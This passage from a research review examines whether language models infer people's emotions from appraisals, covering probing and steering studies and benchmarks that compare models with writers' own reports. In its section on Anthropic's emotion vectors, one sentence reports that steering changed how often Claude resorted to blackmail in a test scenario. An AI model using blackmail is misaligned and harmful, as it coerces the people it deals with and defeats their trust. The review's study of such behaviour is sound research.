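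CoRE asks for these appraisals in the first person, as if the model were in the scene. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose this to avoid assumptions about a character's age, sex or background, and they consider it a more direct way to see how models represent emotions. It is a drawback for emotion prediction, because a model can describe its own imagined reaction to an old home video on the big screen without working out Lucy's. Ackerman also found that even leading models failed to model their own mental states unless they could reason in writing first, which is another reason for caution.

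Bhattacharyya and colleagues first looked for the main ways the ratings varied from scene to scene. Pleasantness was prominent, as it is for people. Effort mattered much more for most models than it had in a 1985 study of people. The next most important theme was who was responsible or in control.

They then checked which ratings best distinguished each emotion. Most of the results match the theory. High ratings for one's own responsibility went with guilt, and enjoyment without obstacles went with happiness. In all seven models, unfairness ratings distinguished anger better than unpleasantness ratings did, which fits Gemma's treatment of John. Less obviously, the best positive sign of fear was effort.

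Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the appraisals by how well they predicted each emotion, and found that the rankings differed between models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, average agreement ranged from 0.02 for surprise to 0.28 for guilt. We would expect more agreement if every model had learned the same theory of emotion. But some of the 16 appraisals are near-duplicates, such as pleasantness and enjoyment, and there were only about 20 scenes per emotion, so the rankings could easily change by chance.

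CoRE also can't show that a model uses these appraisals to choose an emotion, because it compares the model's ratings with the emotion that a scene was meant to evoke. A model could pick "guilt" because the scene resembles other scenes about guilt, and then rate responsibility as high because people who feel guilty are usually responsible.

### Changing an appraisal inside the network

Researchers can test whether appraisals affect the answer by trying to change one inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied these activations in ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used short accounts of real events, whose writers had named their own emotion and rated their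 appraisals. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labelled fear.

Tak and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the emotion from each layer's activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the probes improved up to about layer 10 and hardly at all after that. The other models showed the same pattern around their middle layers. A probe can only show that information is present, so they also copied activations from one account into the processing of another. When they copied the right middle layers from an account of fear into an account of pride, the model often answered "fear". Copying activations from the early layers had no such effect.

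Next they looked for appraisals. For each one, they found the direction in the activations that best predicted the writers' ratings, removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals, and added the result to the model's activations at layer 9:

x ← x + β · z/‖z‖

Here x is the list of activations, z is the direction for the appraisal, and β sets the strength and sign of the change. Raising "someone else caused this" made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made "guilt" more common. Raising pleasantness led to more answers of joy and pride, while lowering it led to more answers of sadness, guilt and anger. The same changes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

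This is the most direct evidence that appraisals play a part in a model's answers, but it has a serious alternative explanation. Angry writers usually blamed someone else, so the direction that predicts blame may partly be a direction for anger. Adding it would then produce anger without changing how the model represents blame. Removing the overlap with other appraisals doesn't solve this, because the overlap with the emotion remains. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

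Simple probes read the appraisals poorly in the early layers and best towards the end, after the emotion had already stabilised. If the model computed emotions from appraisals, we might expect the appraisals to become readable first. But they could be present earlier in a form that simple probes miss, so this order doesn't show whether the model computes emotions from them.

The results also cover only accounts on which the model already agreed with the writer. The models matched the writer's label roughly 40% of the time or somewhat more, and Tak and colleagues excluded the rest because they wanted to study how models do the task when they succeed. We therefore don't know what happens inside a model when it gets a case wrong. Tak and colleagues also changed appraisals only in the smallest of the ten models.

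### Grief without the word "grief"

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objected that earlier studies used texts full of emotion words, so their probes might have been detecting words like "devastated". This overstates the problem, since the cobbler and knife examples contain no emotion words, but his own test is stricter. He wrote 96 scenes that convey eight emotions only through situations and behaviour. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand across from the woman's seat.

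Probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in six models with one to nine billion parameters. Without emotion words, the probes were slightly worse at telling the eight emotions apart. Their scores, where 1 is perfect separation, fell from about 1.00 to between 0.93 and 0.95 in the one-billion-parameter models, and to about 0.98 or 0.99 in the larger ones.

So these models do more than spot emotion words. It is less clear whether they do more than recognise stock events, because an urn and an empty place at the table are very closely tied to grief. Keeman made it harder to rely on stock events by spreading each emotion over three subjects, so that some of the grief scenes concern a ruined career or a break-up. But none of his scenes pairs an urn with a character who feels relieved.

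### What Claude represents about an overdose

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic examined the activations of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave a direction, or "emotion vector", for each word.

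These vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken Tylenol and are no longer in pain. When the dose changes from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers, although almost every word is the same. A simple link between painkillers and relief wouldn't produce this increase.

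But the user feels great and doesn't seem to know they are in danger, much like Little Red Riding Hood outside the cottage. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the signal as the model's assessment of the situation, not as the user's emotion. A model asked how the user feels would have to set that assessment aside.

Claude can track which person feels which emotion, at least when the text states it. After reading that one person is calm and another is angry, it reactivates the vector for that person's emotion when the text mentions either one again. It apparently retrieves the emotion from the earlier text when it becomes relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that it keeps a running record of each person's mood.

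They also showed that adding emotion vectors changes what Claude writes and does, including how often it uses blackmail in a test scenario. This matters for safety, but it is weak evidence about how the model infers a character's feelings. Steering a model this way also isn't a demanding test of understanding. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that it works in a model with 124 million parameters, a tenth the size of the smallest model Tak and colleagues used.

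Evidence that a model represents the cause before the emotion would help answer this question. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes close to providing it, for a model that also processes images. Some of the model's internal units respond to causes and intentions, such as killing, and units in later layers respond to the resulting emotion, such as anger. However, killing is an event, whereas an appraisal is what the event means to someone, which would presumably differ between the widow and the murderer.

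### A theory of emotion or a mass of associations?

These results could mean that models have learned roughly how appraisals produce emotions. They would then work out what the character wants and believes, compare it with what happened, and derive the feeling. Alternatively, models may have learned so many pairings of situations and feelings that a new scene nearly always resembles a familiar one.

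Associations explain Amy's case poorly. Neither her joy nor her place at the state college indicates by itself what she wanted, yet GPT-4 Turbo got 89% of the questions about goals right. Associations also don't easily explain the results for the Tylenol dose, or how o1 could change its answer for most of TRACE's pairs. Models could be associating feelings with combinations of facts, such as happiness with wanting something and getting it, but a pattern that works for whatever the character wants is already a small piece of theory.

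*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a better case for associations. Human writing contains many relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model trained to predict that writing may simply learn them. Steering doesn't rule this out, because features that encode these relations can affect a model's output by helping it predict text. The argument is mainly about whether models have emotions of their own, but it also weakens the inference from Tak and colleagues' steering results that a model reasons from appraisals.

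Two results are the hardest to explain if the models have learned a theory: Gemma's prediction that a man who has just won $10,000 would be angry, and GPT-4o's failure to treat fruit and films alike. Someone who understood why unfairness makes people angry would ask who had suffered from it. Missing knowledge of the world could explain some failures. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models expect a character to be wrong about what is in a transparent bag. Spelling out what transparency implies removes many of these errors, so the models could represent beliefs but had misjudged what the character could see. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors about John, because the story states whom he holds responsible and the models could repeat it.

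Most of the clearest failures come from small or older models, so we may learn little from them about the best current ones. For the models tested, the evidence supports different readings for different appraisals. The models handle goals fairly well in both directions but blame much less reliably, even though CoRE's models linked guilt to responsibility when asked about it directly. A model like this would usually infer that Lucy feels bad about the video. It would be more likely to make a mistake about whom she blames, which determines whether the right answer is embarrassment or anger.

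## How close do models come to what the person reports having felt?

Lucy is fictional, so no one could ask her whom she blamed for the video or what she felt when she saw it. The panel could only judge what someone in her position would most likely feel. Several datasets now pair real people's accounts of events with the emotions those people reported. On most measures, good models match the reports about as closely as human readers do, or slightly more closely, but neither models nor readers match them very closely.

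### What a person's own report can settle

*Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who wrote, "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt." Most readers thought the writer was sad, but the writer had been proud. Readers who chose sadness assumed the writer had no control over the situation, whereas pride was associated with being in control. An expert panel would probably choose sadness too. That may be the best answer for most people who arrange a funeral, but it is wrong for this writer, and a reader could not tell that from the sentence alone.

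Writers may also misreport their feelings because they forget, lack the right word or choose a more flattering one. Even when a report is accurate, the text may omit facts that a reader needs to infer the feeling. A reader who makes the best possible inference about the funeral is still marked wrong. The highest achievable score is therefore below 100%, by an unknown amount. Human readers' scores are a useful comparison because they show how well other people do with the same text.

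### Readers agree with one another more than with the writer

*Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2023) introduced crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 short accounts. Each writer described an event that had caused a particular emotion and rated it on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden it was and who was responsible. For each of 1,200 of these accounts, five readers then guessed the writer's emotion and ratings, with the words for the target emotion hidden.

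The readers' guesses about appraisals were fairly poor. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, compared these guesses with the writers' own ratings on a five-point scale, using root-mean-square error, a measure of typical distance that gives large misses extra weight. The error was around 1.6 points for most appraisals. It was lowest for pleasantness (1.2) and highest for whether the writer could easily live with the consequences (1.8). If the writers' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, someone who answered 3 every time would have an error of 1.4.

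GPT-4's ratings were slightly closer than the readers' to the writers' own on at least 20 of the 21 appraisals, with a typical error of about 1.45. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used the same accounts to test whether GPT-4 agrees more with writers or readers when the two differ. But Sun and colleagues summarise the result as closer agreement with observers than with the people who had the experience. That is understandable, because GPT-4 and the readers work from the same few sentences. So models may score better against an answer key written by observers, even expert ones, than against the experiencers' own answers.

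Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, found a similar pattern in social media posts that combine text and an image. They collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 authors, who labelled the emotions each post expressed. Three readers then judged each of 1,440 posts. The table gives F1 scores.

| Emotion | Two readers compared | Reader compared with author | Trained model compared with author |
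|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The difference is clearest for joy. Two readers usually agree on whether a post expresses joy, but they agree much less with the author. High agreement among readers therefore doesn't show that they are right about what the author felt. Taking a majority vote doesn't help much either. Three readers voting together scored 0.48, compared with 0.47 for one reader. This suggests that readers tend to make the same mistakes, since a vote should have removed more of them if they were unrelated.

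The model in the table had trained on other authors' labels for 5,760 posts, which gave it an advantage. Without such training, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.49, still about level with the readers. Readers did better when they understood the event behind the post as the author did, but the post alone often didn't make that possible. The labels describe what authors meant to express, which may differ from what they felt.

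### A thousand recent events

CAREBench, which Sun and colleagues released in May 2026, comes closer to testing felt emotion. It collects accounts from 1,000 people in Britain or the United States. A chatbot asked each person what had happened, what they had wanted and how it had made them feel, then combined their answers into a short account for them to correct. They also explained their appraisals in their own words, rated 22 statements such as "This situation is under my control", and chose any number of emotions from ten positive and ten negative groups.

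Writers could report several emotions. Of them, 456 reported at least one positive emotion and 771 at least one negative one, so at least 227 reported both. Writers who felt something positive chose four groups of positive emotions on average. Observers chose fewer, so they may have simplified other people's feelings.

Some accounts state the writer's emotions because the chatbot asked about feelings. In one, a family boards a plane for a surprise trip to Disneyland Paris, and the airline cancels the flight just before take-off. The writer reports being very angry and heartbroken. A model can read the anger in the text without inferring it from the situation, although it still has to infer any emotions the writer left out. CAREBench therefore partly tests whether models and observers can recognise stated emotions.

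The table compares six models with the average individual observer. Example-F1 is calculated for each account and then averaged, while micro-F1 pools the labels from all accounts. A lower appraisal error is better.

| | Negative, example-F1 | Negative, micro-F1 | Positive, example-F1 | Positive, micro-F1 | Appraisal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average observer | 0.564 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.525 | 0.389 |
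| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | 0.621 | 0.490 | 0.535 | 0.357 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.556 | 0.517 | 0.365 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.617 | 0.607 | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.395 |
| PsyLLM | 0.593 | 0.570 | 0.441 | 0.451 | 0.349 |
| EmoLLaMA | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.383 | 0.443 |

On negative emotions, five of the six models beat the average observer on both measures. On positive emotions, observers are well ahead of every model on example-F1, but Claude is slightly ahead of observers on micro-F1 and also leads on macro-F1 (0.499 against 0.470). Sun and colleagues' conclusion that models fall short on positive emotions therefore depends on the measure.

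One likely reason is that more than half the writers reported no positive emotion. Suppose the Disneyland writer is one of them, and a model adds "love" because the children are in the story. If two empty lists count as a perfect match, that mistake lowers the model's example-F1 for the account from 1 to 0, but in micro-F1 it is only one wrong label among thousands. Claude often made this kind of mistake. It found 77% of the cases of love, but only 45% of its "love" labels were correct. Observers found 55% of the cases, and 56% of their labels were correct.

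Models also missed hope more often than observers did. Observers recognized it in 60% of the writers who reported it, Claude in 43% and GPT-5.2 in 32%. An account of a bad week may contain few signs of hope, since hope concerns what the person expects to happen next.

Observers overestimated guilt. When an observer chose guilt, the writer had also chosen it only 21% of the time, compared with 38% when Claude chose it. Strangers may be quick to see blame, or some writers may have felt guilty and preferred not to say so. The data can't distinguish these explanations because CAREBench treats the writer's report as correct.

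PsyLLM had extra training on counselling dialogues, and EmoLLaMA had extra training on emotion data. PsyLLM came closest to the writers' appraisal ratings but was next to last at choosing the right emotions.

There is weaker evidence that models explain appraisals worse than people do. Two evaluators compared written explanations for 100 accounts with the writers' own. They judged 57% of Claude's explanations and 45% of the observers' to be consistent with the writer's. When they chose the single best explanation, they picked the observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%, but they rarely agreed on which was best (kappa = 0.10). Automatic scoring by shared words ranked EmoLLaMA first, although it was the weakest model on emotions.

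### What happens when a model gets the person's reasons

Sun and colleagues then gave the models the writers' explanations along with the accounts. All six models' appraisal ratings came closer to the writers'. Llama's error, for example, fell from 0.395 to 0.343. Most models also improved on micro-F1 and macro-F1 for emotions, but example-F1 hardly changed. The explanations seem to have led the models to name more emotions, both ones the writers had felt and ones they hadn't. The writers' numerical ratings did more than their explanations to improve the models' estimates of how strong the emotions were.

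In another test, each model first wrote its own explanations and then used them to predict the emotions. Example-F1 for negative emotions fell for all six models. GPT-5.2 dropped from 0.630 to 0.527, below the average observer's score, and Claude dropped from 0.639 to 0.584.

Sun and colleagues noticed that models used exaggerated emotional language in these explanations. One writer had bet on Michigan in a basketball game that the team lost. When asked about control, the writer said they had none because they were watching from home. Claude, answering as the same person, mentioned losing money and feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". If a model then treats "powerless" as evidence, it may infer despair when the writer was only annoyed.

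This fits the results on EmoBench and TRACE, where step-by-step instructions barely helped. However, Sun and colleagues switched off the models' extended thinking after a pilot showed no significant gain from it. Short first-person answers to five questions may also be a poor substitute for reasoning freely about an account.

The last of these tests replaced the writer's explanation with an observer's. Sun and colleagues picked cases where the writer and observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint. One writer's friend had lost her mother, who was 96 and had been ill for some time. The writer felt that the situation had neither helped nor hurt, while an observer, answering as the writer, said it had hurt because someone they knew had died. Replacing the writer's explanation with the observer's should make a model predict more negative emotion.

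Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen usually changed their appraisal ratings in the direction that the human ratings differed. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMA hardly at all. Yet Llama and PsyLLM had beaten the observers on negative emotions, so they apparently got many answers right without using the appraisals much. For all six models, labels for positive emotions responded less than labels for negative ones.

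These results are stronger evidence than those from CoRE, which has no ratings from people who lived through its scenes. But they don't show that models reason from appraisals. An explanation containing the word "hurt" could raise the predicted distress through word association alone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove causal reasoning.

### Models don't disagree the way people do

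Five observers who read the same account can give five different ratings of how much control the writer had. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's repeated answers vary in the same way. They used only the four open models, with settings that encouraged varied answers. In some runs they gave the model an observer's age, background and personality, and in others they explained the appraisals to it.

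The models reproduced the observers' disagreement poorly. For each account, the researchers checked whether the appraisal on which a model varied most was also the one on which the observers disagreed most. Qwen's matched 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a random choice among the 22 appraisals. Its full ranking of the appraisals correlated weakly with the observers' ranking, at 0.20, and the other three models did worse. Personal profiles helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Explanations helped more consistently, raising Qwen's correlation to 0.27.

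The small number of observers probably explains some of this failure. With five ratings drawn from a bell curve, an estimate of their spread is typically off by about a third, so a second panel of five would also disagree with the first about which appraisals are most contested. Without a second panel, we can't tell how close a perfect model would get. But Qwen's result is so near chance that noise in the ratings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

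Sun and colleagues acknowledge that having five observers on 500 accounts limits how precisely they can measure disagreement. They also warn that the chatbot may have added details to the accounts, that people chose to write about far more negative events than positive ones, and that the results may not apply beyond English speakers in Britain and America.

### Guessing the author's own word

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses emotions that people had already named in their own posts, so nobody had to be asked for labels. Its test, EXPRESS, contains 33,679 Reddit posts. A program searched for phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word and hid that word, which the model has to fill in. The hidden words cover 251 emotions. The posts average 259 words, so a model often has a good deal of background to use.

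GPT-4o, one of 14 models tested, gave the exact word the post's author had used 31% of the time, and 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers. To give credit for near-synonyms, Shu and colleagues also used a dictionary that links each word to any of ten categories: eight basic emotions, positive feeling and negative feeling. "Angry" and "furious" have the same links, so either counted as a match for the other. Even then, GPT-4o matched the author's word on all ten categories only 39% of the time, or 44% with the four examples.

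Many errors were small, such as writing "grateful" for "thankful", "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". Models also overused a few words, particularly "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", where the people posting had said they were restless, disheartened or irritated. Telling models to think step by step lowered their average score. Giving GPT-4o the full text of long posts, about 1,000 extra words on average, made no difference.

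A model can fill in a missing emotion word without working out the feeling from the situation. In one post, the missing word is "afraid", which describes how someone feels after getting a film role, but the remaining text says they are "scared" that the director will discover they can't act. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained specifically to fill in missing words, predicted the exact word 32% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o without examples. The posts date from 2009 to 2024, so they may also have been in some models' training data.

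A smaller check by Shu and colleagues is the most relevant to expert labels. It used 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word and the author's had different links in the dictionary. Three specialists in emotion chose the better word without knowing which was GPT-4o's. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89. They judged the two equally good in five cases, and in the other 22 all three gave different answers. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.21).

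The 97 to 89 split could be chance, so the specialists showed no clear preference for the words people had used about themselves. If the specialists' choices had been the answer key, GPT-4o's word would have been marked right and the poster's wrong on almost half of the posts. The specialists more often cited a match with the surrounding text when they chose the poster's word, and greater specificity or a better fit with the emotion's definition when they chose GPT-4o's. An expert panel writing an answer key could also prefer textbook wording.

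### Reading a user turn by turn

An account written afterwards describes an emotion that has had time to settle. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 adults in the United States had 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as debt, siblings and dating. They could use 20 emotion words to mark any turn at which their mood shifted. At each turn, they also compared three possible replies: the chatbot's original, a second that took their preferences into account, and one they had written themselves.

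Eleven other models then read the conversations and predicted the participants' answers. Their F1 scores for emotion ranged from 0.106 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 0.141 for GPT-5.5. Three people who tried the same task scored higher, between 0.168 and 0.192, but they read only seven of the 200 conversations used to score the models, so the comparison is rough.

The word list makes the task harder. It includes "jittery", "alert" and "active", but not "sad", "happy" or "relieved". Someone talking about a break-up has to choose something like "distressed" or "upset". The list also has both "scared" and "afraid", and a model gets no F1 credit for choosing the wrong one. With partial credit for similar emotions, the models scored between 0.227 and 0.278.

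On that more lenient measure, the models averaged 0.310 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. All 11 models showed this gap, which would be worrying in a tool people use for emotional support. But the groups had only six and five people, so one or two participants who expressed themselves unusually could account for much of the gap.

Accuracy at reading emotions was almost unrelated to accuracy at predicting which reply the participant preferred, with a correlation of 0.03 across the models and conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted preferences best, getting 65% of the comparisons right, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5.5, which had the best emotion score, got 54%. FACET found a similar gap between predicting emotions and conversing well.

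The low correlation doesn't show that understanding feelings is useless in conversation. All the emotion scores were low, and 10 of the 11 models scored within 0.01 of each other, so there was little difference in skill to affect anything else. Predicting someone's favourite reply is also a different task from writing a good one. When Mistral Large rated replies the models had written, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.09 with the emotion scores, but no participant rated those replies.

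AttuneBench also provides a small test of how stable people's own answers are. One of the three people predicting the answers had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person chose the same reply as before in 60% of comparisons, gave the same yes-or-no answers about what they had wanted from the chatbot about 80% of the time, and changed their rating of how well it had met their needs. This is only one person and one conversation, but if the result is typical, Opus 4.7's 65% may be close to the best score anyone could get.

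### Checking experts against experiencers

An expert-labelled test could include some real accounts, with every statement of feeling removed before the panel labels them. Comparing the experts' labels and the model's answers with what the writers reported would show how often the experts were in line with the writers, and whether a model that agrees with the experts also identifies what the writers said they felt.

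Suppose the panel correctly names the writer's emotion in 65 of 100 accounts, and two models each agree with the panel on 80. The first model's 80 matches include all 65 accounts the panel got right and 15 it got wrong, while the second's include 50 it got right and 30 it got wrong. Both models score 80% against the expert key, but 30 of the answers counted as correct for the second model differ from what the writer felt. With 100 accounts, the margin of error on the panel's 65% would be about nine points, small enough to distinguish a fairly reliable panel from a poor one.

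A subset like this could also reveal systematic errors. If 30 of 40 funeral organisers reported pride and the panel kept answering "sadness", the panel would be wrong about the typical organiser. A single proud organiser would be weak evidence of such an error, because even a panel that always chooses the most likely emotion will be wrong about some people.

Researchers can't compare model answers with the person's own report for most current items, because Lucy, Alfonso and the people in CHIARO and EmoScene are invented. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021) recommends collecting appraisals and emotions directly from the person who had the experience where possible. Researchers could still ask people who had been in Lucy's position, but details such as the brother and the video would differ in each case.

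Real accounts can't entirely replace invented scenes, because a writer can change one fact about Lucy and leave everything else the same. Someone who fell ill the day before an interview can report how that felt, but not how the same illness would have felt the day after the interview.
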